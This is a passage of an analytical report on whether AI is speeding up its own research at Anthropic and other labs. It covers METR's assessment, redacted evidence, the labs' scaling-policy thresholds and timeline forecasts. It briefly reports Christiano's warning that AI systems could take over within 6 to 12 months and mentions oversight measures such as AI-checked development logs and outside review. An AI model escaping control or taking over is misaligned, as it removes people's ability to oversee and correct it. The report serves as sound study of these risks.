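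METR's guess was that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The percentage applies to the increase in pace. If progress is twice as fast as before, the increase equals the whole of the old pace, and AI supplies 0.8 of it. AI by itself would then have made progress 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Overall acceleration | AI's part, if it explains 80% | AI's part, if it explains half |
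|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The corrected staff estimates implied that AI had made overall progress about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. This range is consistent with METR's central judgement if AI accounts for somewhat less than 80% of the increase, or if the increase is somewhat less than a doubling.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also uses compute for experiments. If AI makes each researcher more productive, the company has reason to give researchers more chips to match, and some of the resulting progress then comes from the chips.

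The argument uses Greenblatt's rule that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI triples research labour and the company also triples its research compute, beyond the usual growth in both, software progress becomes 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.83 times as fast, so AI accounts for 0.83 of the total increase of 2, or 41%.

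But AI's share of the speed-up depends on which input is counted first. The extra compute alone would have made progress 1.64 times as fast, and adding AI raises that to 3 times, so AI explains 68% of the speed-up if compute is counted first. Both figures are valid, because labour and compute multiply each other and part of the gain comes from the combination. The 41% measures what AI would have achieved without more chips, which is the relevant figure for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The 68% is the share of the speed-up the company would lose if it had the chips but no AI.

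How strongly this argument applies to Anthropic depends on how much its research compute grew beyond its earlier trend, since a company can want more chips for its researchers and be unable to get them. The argument also treats compute as a rival explanation to AI, although by its own logic AI made the extra compute worth having. An effect of AI that works through the company's decisions about chips still counts as an effect of AI for premise 2. The role of compute matters a great deal for premise 4, because growth that needs matching amounts of compute stops when no more chips are available.

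METR's estimate of 80% could still be right, because the team saw measures of algorithmic progress that outsiders haven't seen. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, points out that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the attribution. Without those reasons, outsiders can say that AI probably contributed a substantial part of the increase, but they can't tell whether it was a third or nearly all of it.

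### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published text. METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR published a table of information it had seen but could not describe. The table includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are almost exactly the quantities needed for the growth models, because algorithmic progress bears on the returns to research effort, and details of bottlenecks would help show how well labour can replace compute.

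According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is believable, because a rival could save months by learning which methods had worked. In an X post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to pin down. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The same commercial reason for secrecy applies to nearly everything that would show how fast a company is moving, so companies will often be least willing to publish the evidence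 that matters most for judging whether recursive self-improvement is imminent.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company had exceeded 2 overall. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. Every sentence in the public version was defensible, but readers would have thought the company was further from 2 than its own figures suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed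 the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check some of METR's work. They can fit their own lines to the public index scores of Anthropic's released models, as nostalgebraist did, run those models on new tests, and see how much METR's published estimates change under different assumptions. They cannot recompute the main estimate of 1.9 without the internal models' scores, and they have no way to check the 80%.

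### Whether the pace can continue

METR found no evident bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next twelve months. This finding bears directly on premise 4, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats it as an important part of the result. Researchers who have studied a company's compute, staffing and forecasts for eleven weeks are more likely than outsiders to notice an approaching shortage.

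METR's failure to find a bottleneck does not show that there isn't one. Anthropic redacted the details, so nobody else can judge how hard METR looked at each possible bottleneck. Anthropic's staff already report having more ideas than they can pursue, which suggests that something other than ideas limits them now. That limit evidently did not prevent the acceleration so far, and it may slow progress a little without stopping it. Twelve months is also short compared with the time it takes to build data centres or chip factories, so limits on those would mostly take effect later.

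The growth models imply that a doubled pace will fade unless AI keeps getting more useful to researchers. In the earlier example, AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops improving. Software would advance by about 1.8 years' worth in the first year, and training compute would grow by the usual amount. If each supplies half of progress, overall progress that year would be 1.4 times as fast as normal, and the pace would fall to 1.15 times normal by the end of the year. If Anthropic's pace was really still about double in October 2026 and AI was the main reason, the uplift from AI was probably still growing then. The rise in staff estimates during the year also suggests this.

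AI currently speeds up research mostly by helping people do it. METR judged that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. The doubling therefore happened well short of full RSI, and another doubling could happen without reaching it.

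All of these estimates concern tasks with clear goals and gradable results. METR is uncertain how well performance on such tasks reflects broader real-world ability, and in its own tests of evaluation design, models' judgement was improving but barely adequate. If AI has doubled the pace only on well-specified tasks, the next models will be much better at the engineering and experiments that already go fastest, but may be only slightly better at choosing which experiments to run. The loop would then speed up that work, but people would still be responsible for deciding what to test.

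## Risk thresholds and what companies have declared

Several large developers publish safety policies that list, in advance, the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Automated AI research is one of these abilities, and Anthropic's policy includes a doubled pace of progress as a threshold for it. Each developer's threshold for automated AI research is therefore a working definition of "close" to recursive self-improvement (RSI).

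### Anthropic's threshold, clause by clause

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), which would be close to full RSI. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that level.

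The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The doubling holds against two earlier rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
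- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth. If compute still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra derived the same threefold speedup in software progress, and it is why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the overall rate.

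The conditions require different amounts of evidence. AI's role only has to be plausible, so METR's guess that AI explains about 80% of the acceleration far exceeds what the policy requires. Further acceleration has to seem likely, but the policy doesn't give a probability or a time limit for "expect".

Anthropic changed the wording twice in 2026 to reach this version. In February, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic replaced the fixed period in April, after readers pointed out that the definition was unclear.

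| Version | Earlier rate used for comparison | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Progress in 2018–2024 | No condition |
| April 2026 | The rate expected without significant help from AI | Possible |
| July 2026 | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate without such help | Likely |

The July change excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, but AI kept it at 10, it would be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. That would meet the first condition under the April wording but not under the July wording, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that if other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, the trend would continue without accelerating. It added that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement"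 and has proved difficult to define.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a category for AI self-improvement with two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels for machine learning research, one for acceleration and one for automation. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, so OpenAI or Google DeepMind may also have changed their wording since these versions.

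| Company | Faster research | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate | Replaces all research scientists and engineers within five times the cost |
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Critical: an AI research scientist better than any human |
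| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Replaces any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

Anthropic's threshold falls between OpenAI's two levels. If an assistant for every researcher doubles research labour, software improves about 1.4 times as fast under Cotra's square-root rule, and overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI could therefore reach its High level well before overall progress doubles in speed, which is Anthropic's threshold. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September sounds much like the High description, although an intern that needs close direction would not match the strong mid-career engineer in that description.

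The Critical level is much further away. If compute and software each normally supply half of progress and compute growth stays the same, software must improve nine times as fast for overall progress to be five times as fast. Under the square-root rule, that takes 81 times the research labour, compared with nine times for Anthropic's doubling. Because the thresholds differ, two companies that both have an acceleration factor of 3 could truthfully report opposite results.

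The thresholds also have different consequences. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach and requires less, so it is more useful as a warning but does less to restrain development. Google DeepMind's acceleration level includes no figure, so an outsider would find it hard to show that Google had crossed it.

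### What Anthropic must do once it has crossed

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests for harmful tendencies in its models. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. For example, they call for a developer to make a strong argument that even states could not misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone, because a company that paused would leave less careful rivals to set the pace of AI development.

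Anthropic had completed or begun some of its own duties before it declared the threshold met. It had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. Declaring the threshold met in November therefore required less new work than it would have in February.

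Anthropic also promises to delay development once the threshold is crossed, but only if it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors have stronger protections than it does. The first case is unlikely to arise soon because OpenAI and Google build models of similar strength. The second requires strong evidence about competitors' safety measures, which those competitors may not provide.

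The most concrete new duty is outside review. When a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. But this duty applies to models, and Anthropic's November decision was about future models and the company's overall pace, so Anthropic could argue that none of its current models has triggered the review.

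### From February's risk report to November's filing

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the February report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support this. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months after the review, Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met through such acceleration.

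METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because by May it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. The report's conclusion may be correct despite its weak evidence, but that weakness matters more when models are closer to the threshold.

They were much closer by the August report, which covered models up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged the threshold not yet met but was less confident than before. The report also described Model 2, a system for internal use only. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5. On the capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead,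 or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for research and left out general skills. If so, an index of general ability could miss some of the progress that matters most for RSI.

METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of this report. The difference from 2 is too small for anyone to measure, but because the figure was below 2, the threshold did not apply to Anthropic. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

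METR judged it plausible in its 5 November review that the July models had crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. A day later, Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by then. Her view is compatible with the researchers' because it concerned the autumn rather than July.

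Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Zinner compared three versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
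| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. One day earlier, it had published an assessment that Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single released model, while the other statement concerns where the company's research is heading. But readers could easily miss the difference, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

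The declaration claims that progress has doubled, and its fourth condition, taken literally, means that Anthropic considers even greater acceleration likely if the trend continues. This is close to premise 3 of the short-path argument. Anthropic can see its own models in training and its own forecasts, so its opinion is some evidence. But the prospectus does not specify how much acceleration the company expects, from which models or when, and METR could not publish some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

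### How the base period and the word "expect" decide the answer

METR measured Anthropic's pace against its average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace, which could be higher. If Anthropic's best run of three model generations in that period was 20% faster than the average, a measured factor of 2 falls to 1.67, which does not meet the threshold.

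The policy also requires a base period without significant help from AI. Anthropic's staff already reported a 50% productivity gain in August 2025. That figure is probably too high, but AI may still have raised the pace in the later part of METR's base period. If AI raised the average pace over the whole period by 10%, METR's main estimate of 1.9 would become about 2.1 relative to the pace without AI, which would meet the threshold.

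The policy also doesn't specify whether the fastest rate "we've observed" includes progress in other companies' models. If it does, the baseline could be the pace that OpenAI reached with reasoning models after 2024. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's present pace is only a little faster than that, so the threshold would be a long way off. The February wording would have made the threshold too easy to reach. By Epoch AI's estimate, frontier progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, so a comparison with 2018–2024 could show a near-doubling without any automated research.

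The word "expect" matters as much as the base period. Suppose the measured factor is 1.6 and rises by 0.1 every three months. A company that looks six months ahead expects 1.8 and has not met the threshold, while one that looks a year ahead expects 2.0 and has met it. The policy supports both answers, even though the companies have the same data and forecast.

A good reason to allow expectations anyway is that waiting for proof could make safeguards one or two model generations late. Faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind the new models is finished, and Anthropic has admitted that it recognized one acceleration only afterwards. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast until it has come true or failed, whereas they can check an observation, at least in principle.

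Even with a fixed base period and only observed progress, a yes-or-no answer would exaggerate small differences. METR's central estimate was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. If those two values mark the ends of an 80% range, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 50%. With a central estimate of 1.8, the chance falls to 37%, and with 2.2 it rises to 61%. The policy does not specify how sure Anthropic must be. A company that follows its central estimate would announce "not met" at 1.8 and "met" at 2.2, even though the evidence has changed only modestly.

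This leaves a lot of room for judgement, and Mowshowitz doubts that any leading developer will apply its thresholds literally. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. The July revision made Anthropic's threshold harder to meet one week before the cut-off date for its August report. The timing could look like the kind of rewriting Mowshowitz expects, but Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, and four months later it declared the stricter version met.

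### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq in October. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Investors will accept such a ratio only if they expect enormous growth, and AI that speeds up its own development is a good reason to expect it.

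Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that "closing the loop" is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't do so. He also thinks the prospectus plays down the dangers and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both choices could appeal to shareholders, who want to hear that the loop will close but not that it could end in disaster.

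Anthropic could also want to raise alarm for reasons unrelated to its share price. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the first concern he gave was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. A company that wants a coordinated slowdown has a motive to argue that the danger is near, whether or not it believes so.

Safety duties and competition, however, discourage companies from declaring the threshold met. Doing so invites scrutiny from outside reviewers and regulators, and questions about why development continues. Rivals also learn that the methods work, which could encourage them to spend more on the same approach. A company can avoid these consequences by reporting "less than 2" for as long as the evidence allows.

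Investors can sue over a prospectus that hides an important risk, while a premature warning costs little, so companies tend to include every warning they can think of. The August report carried no comparable penalty for saying "not yet", and saying "met" would have brought new duties. Anthropic therefore had a reason to say "not yet" in August and "met" in November even if nothing had changed. Something probably had changed, because METR saw newer internal models in the autumn that made a lasting acceleration more plausible, but readers cannot tell from the wording alone how much of the shift was due to evidence.

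Anthropic's governance limits these pressures only partly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect directors and request outside reviews, though it requested none for the August report. But under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, both co-founders, make the final judgement on each risk report.

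Outside reviewers are the main check on these declarations, and Anthropic decides how much they see. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the published version. METR's estimate still deserves more weight than Anthropic's declaration, because METR had no shares to sell and had not expected to find much acceleration.

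## Forecasts and expert judgement

METR's assessment ends in October 2026, so forecasting when AI will take over the research requires going beyond the data. Some forecasters extend a trend, such as the growth of time horizons. Others build a model in which AI's help with research leads to better AI, and run it forward. Many then consider both kinds of result, allow for what seems to be missing, and give an opinion.

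Forecasts can differ by years even when they come from one person. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that an earlier model by the group predicted a superhuman AI programmer in December 2028. But Eli Lifland, a member of the group, gave 2030 as his own forecast because he expected the model to contain errors nobody had found.

A date also means little without its milestone. The AI Futures Project uses these:

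- **Automated coder:** a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The superhuman AI researcher resembles Cotra's "parity" and is the closest of the three to full RSI. A company that had one could still keep its human researchers, because people and AI together might do better than AI alone.

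### The AI Futures Project's update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

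METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to the 1.8 obtained by simple arithmetic from METR's central figures. Their August model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

Lifland and colleagues used the same model to turn the speed-up into a date. Each run starts from a different set of guesses about unknowns such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. It then calculates how much of the research AI does, how much faster software improves as a result, and how capable the next AI models are. They kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Half of those runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May,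 the dates moved later because the remaining runs were accelerating less sharply.

This procedure treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. Suppose the old model gave a 4% chance to a speed-up near 1.7 and a 40% chance to one near 1.2, and that METR would be five times as likely to report its result if the true value were 1.7 than if it were 1.2. The odds of 1.7 against 1.2 are then 20 to 40, so 1.2 is still twice as likely. If the old model was wrong to consider 1.7 so improbable, its predictions for the period after November are also hard to trust, and Lifland and colleagues do think it was wrong somewhere. The February 2027 date therefore deserves little weight, and the group's own forecast is less extreme.

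They also tried simpler methods:

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent faster pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each capability point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of the work AI leads | Late 2027 |
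| Reported uplift | Estimates by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, filtered | Runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw mainly on data about Anthropic and several start from METR's estimate. One error could therefore move most of the dates together. The August update had a similar problem. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him basically the same answer, but he had chosen the inputs to all three by judgement, and the group acknowledged that existing views could have influenced such choices.

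The research-taste method is the most informative of the simple ones because it gives a date of 2027 without assuming any further acceleration, but it requires a guess about how good AI's taste already is. In the typical run of the filtered model, AI matched a median researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the August update cites, put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste. These results fit the model, but the tasks had verifiable answers, so they may have left out the judgements that are hardest to automate.

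### How the date depends on reported uplift

The August update explains the uplift method in enough detail for readers to try other inputs. The method subtracts 1 from the uplift in coding, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These inputs put the automated coder in spring 2028.

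Changing the starting value has a large effect:

| Uplift in October 2026 | Time to reach 20 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 months | February 2028 |
| 6 | 10 months | August 2027 |
| 12, as staff reported | 4 months | February 2027 |

The staff polls covered people's work in general, while Kokotajlo's threshold is for coding, so none of these dates is a forecast. But correcting the polls for the biases measured in other surveys makes the dates six months to a year later. The doubling time matters about as much. Kokotajlo got 3.5 months from Anthropic's surveys after adjusting for an unusually strong model, then lengthened it to five months, partly because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

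The forecasters then adjust for what the model leaves out. In August, Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors and the chance that good training data runs short. Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. He also added a one-in-four chance that some unforeseen step prevents AI from reaching top-expert level within six months of that milestone. These adjustments are guesses, as are many of the model's inputs.

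### Shorter and longer extrapolations

Time horizons are the simplest trend to extend. They are now about one working week, and at eight- to tenfold growth a year they would reach 10 to 15 working weeks by the end of 2027. Nobody knows whether a horizon of that length, or of any finite length, is enough to replace a research team, so the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to uplift.

In November, Cotra wrote that a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She described the tenfold uplift behind her argument as very uncertain, and she had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

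A simple example shows how such a result can arise. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again with each further year's worth of progress at the old rate. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after takes three, and the total stays under twelve months however many follow. If each doubling requires two years' worth of progress instead, the limit is two years. If the pace rises steadily with each year's worth, to three times the old rate, then four times, there is no limit, but ten years' worth still takes only about two years. METR's data cannot distinguish these cases. AI improves very quickly in 2027 in all of them, and that is a safer conclusion than any date for superintelligence.

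In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The bell curve used earlier to interpret the index gives similar dates. If the average keeps rising by 0.15 of a level per month, half of the work will reach AL5 in about May 2027 and 90% in the autumn.

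This assumes that the step from AL4 to AL5 is as large as the step from AL3 to AL4. If it is twice as large, half of the work reaches AL5 around the end of 2027, and 90% in the spring of 2028. The levels are an ordered list of descriptions, so the index does not define how large each step is.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models from human feedback, gave a series of talks in November and was interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said that very rapid progress was on course to begin very soon and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. His warning concerns loss of control rather than the automation of research, and a serious warning can be justified even when the event is unlikely.

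Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but that some people are wrong to treat it as the expected outcome. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is early by most standards but leaves several years for bottlenecks to appear.

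### Company targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it announced its research intern. The intern can handle tasks of about three days. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, they will grow 23- to 32-fold in those 18 months, to three to five months of work. The target is therefore roughly in line with the present trend. A system that can carry out a five-month project would be an automated researcher only if it could also choose the project.

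Musk gave earlier dates for xAI (possibly the end of 2026, and 2027 at the latest), but he did not say how to measure full automation or name any intermediate steps, so his dates provide little evidence.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but argues that it should be more precise and include intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. The post proposes a more precise version and some intermediate predictions, and concludes that Anthropic's prediction will probably not come true.

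Companies know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but a target also motivates staff and attracts investors. OpenAI's date is more useful than the others because the company set an earlier target toward the same goal and reported on it.

### Reasons to expect a later date

Much of the disagreement concerns what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli's main objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is that METR's report covers only AI research. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as one more milestone of AI research. People with longer timelines usually dispute this step, arguing that AI would first need data from other fields, which takes time to collect however clever the researcher is. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% figure, but it does not affect the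 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Tadepalli also returns to experiment compute as an alternative explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's rule implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no more help from AI.

Tadepalli tests the staff's reported uplift by calculating what it would imply. With an uplift of 7, which Tadepalli had earlier used to explain METR's result, a company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its AI models. The 98% figure follows if the staff's combined work grows only with the square root of their number, because working seven times as fast is then worth about 50 times as many researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

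OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use current frontier models instead of GPT-5.2, a model from 2025. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3, but that is relative to using an older AI model rather than working without AI. If GPT-5.2 already made people 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2, which is still far below 12. The question has the advantage of making people think about what they would sacrifice.

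Google DeepMind's recovery gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but by November its newest Gemini models had largely closed the gap. If progress depended mostly on having better internal models, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. The recovery is evidence against the idea that the leader's advantage is already compounding. It is weaker evidence about the speed of the whole industry, because a follower can copy methods that others have shown to work, and DeepMind also uses AI in its research.

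Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people often draw together. METR's findings strongly suggest that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought. They are only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages:

1. More capable models supply more research labour. The evidence for this stage is much stronger than he expected, because capabilities rose by only about two years' worth while AI labour rose a great deal.
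2. More labour raises total research effort. Here he changed his mind only slightly. The doubling counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in compute, but not against a ceiling at several times today's pace.
3. More research effort produces more capable models. This looks a bit stronger, since some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably did not come from AI.

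Anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should give more weight to the third stage, because something must explain why progress sped up. This does not apply if other inputs, such as staff or experiment compute, grew a lot, as Tadepalli proposes. Davidson concludes that it is still uncertain whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without an explosion.

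Before METR's report, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. If the loop's strength corresponds to f in the growth models, his estimate puts f at 0.1 to 0.2. Software would then improve 11–25% faster than without the loop. If software supplies half of overall progress, overall progress would be only 6–13% faster.

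METR's central estimate is far above that, and even its low value of 1.3 implies a 24% gain from AI if AI explains 80% of the acceleration. So either AI contributed much less than METR thinks, or Naam's loop is too weak. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data could change the conclusion.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objected in September to the conclusions people drew from Anthropic's automation index. He wrote that delegating tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress and starting an intelligence explosion are different things, and that evidence for one does not establish the next. He cited software development as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is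 unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but too hard to specify for anyone to delegate it.

METR's later findings weaken one part of this argument, because capabilities at Anthropic did improve faster as AI took on more of the work. They do not weaken the rest, since METR measured progress only on tasks that someone had already specified. Narayanan also warns that companies may all get similar ideas from similar models. Individual researchers would then produce more while the field advanced more slowly, and nobody would notice until later.

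In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that people should take the possibility of full RSI seriously and that it could invalidate his view of AI as a "normal technology". But he claims that no achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the remaining bottlenecks are outside the laboratory.

Some well-known researchers reject the discussion more broadly. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) quotes Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calling superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an October interview. His explanation is that many of the young people who worry about it have never built products with engineering discipline and live among others who share the idea. That is a good reason not to count their agreement as independent evidence, but it does not address the measurements.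 *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called Anthropic's chief executive deluded. Someone could agree with LeCun about extinction and still expect AI to automate its own development next year.

### How earlier forecasts have done

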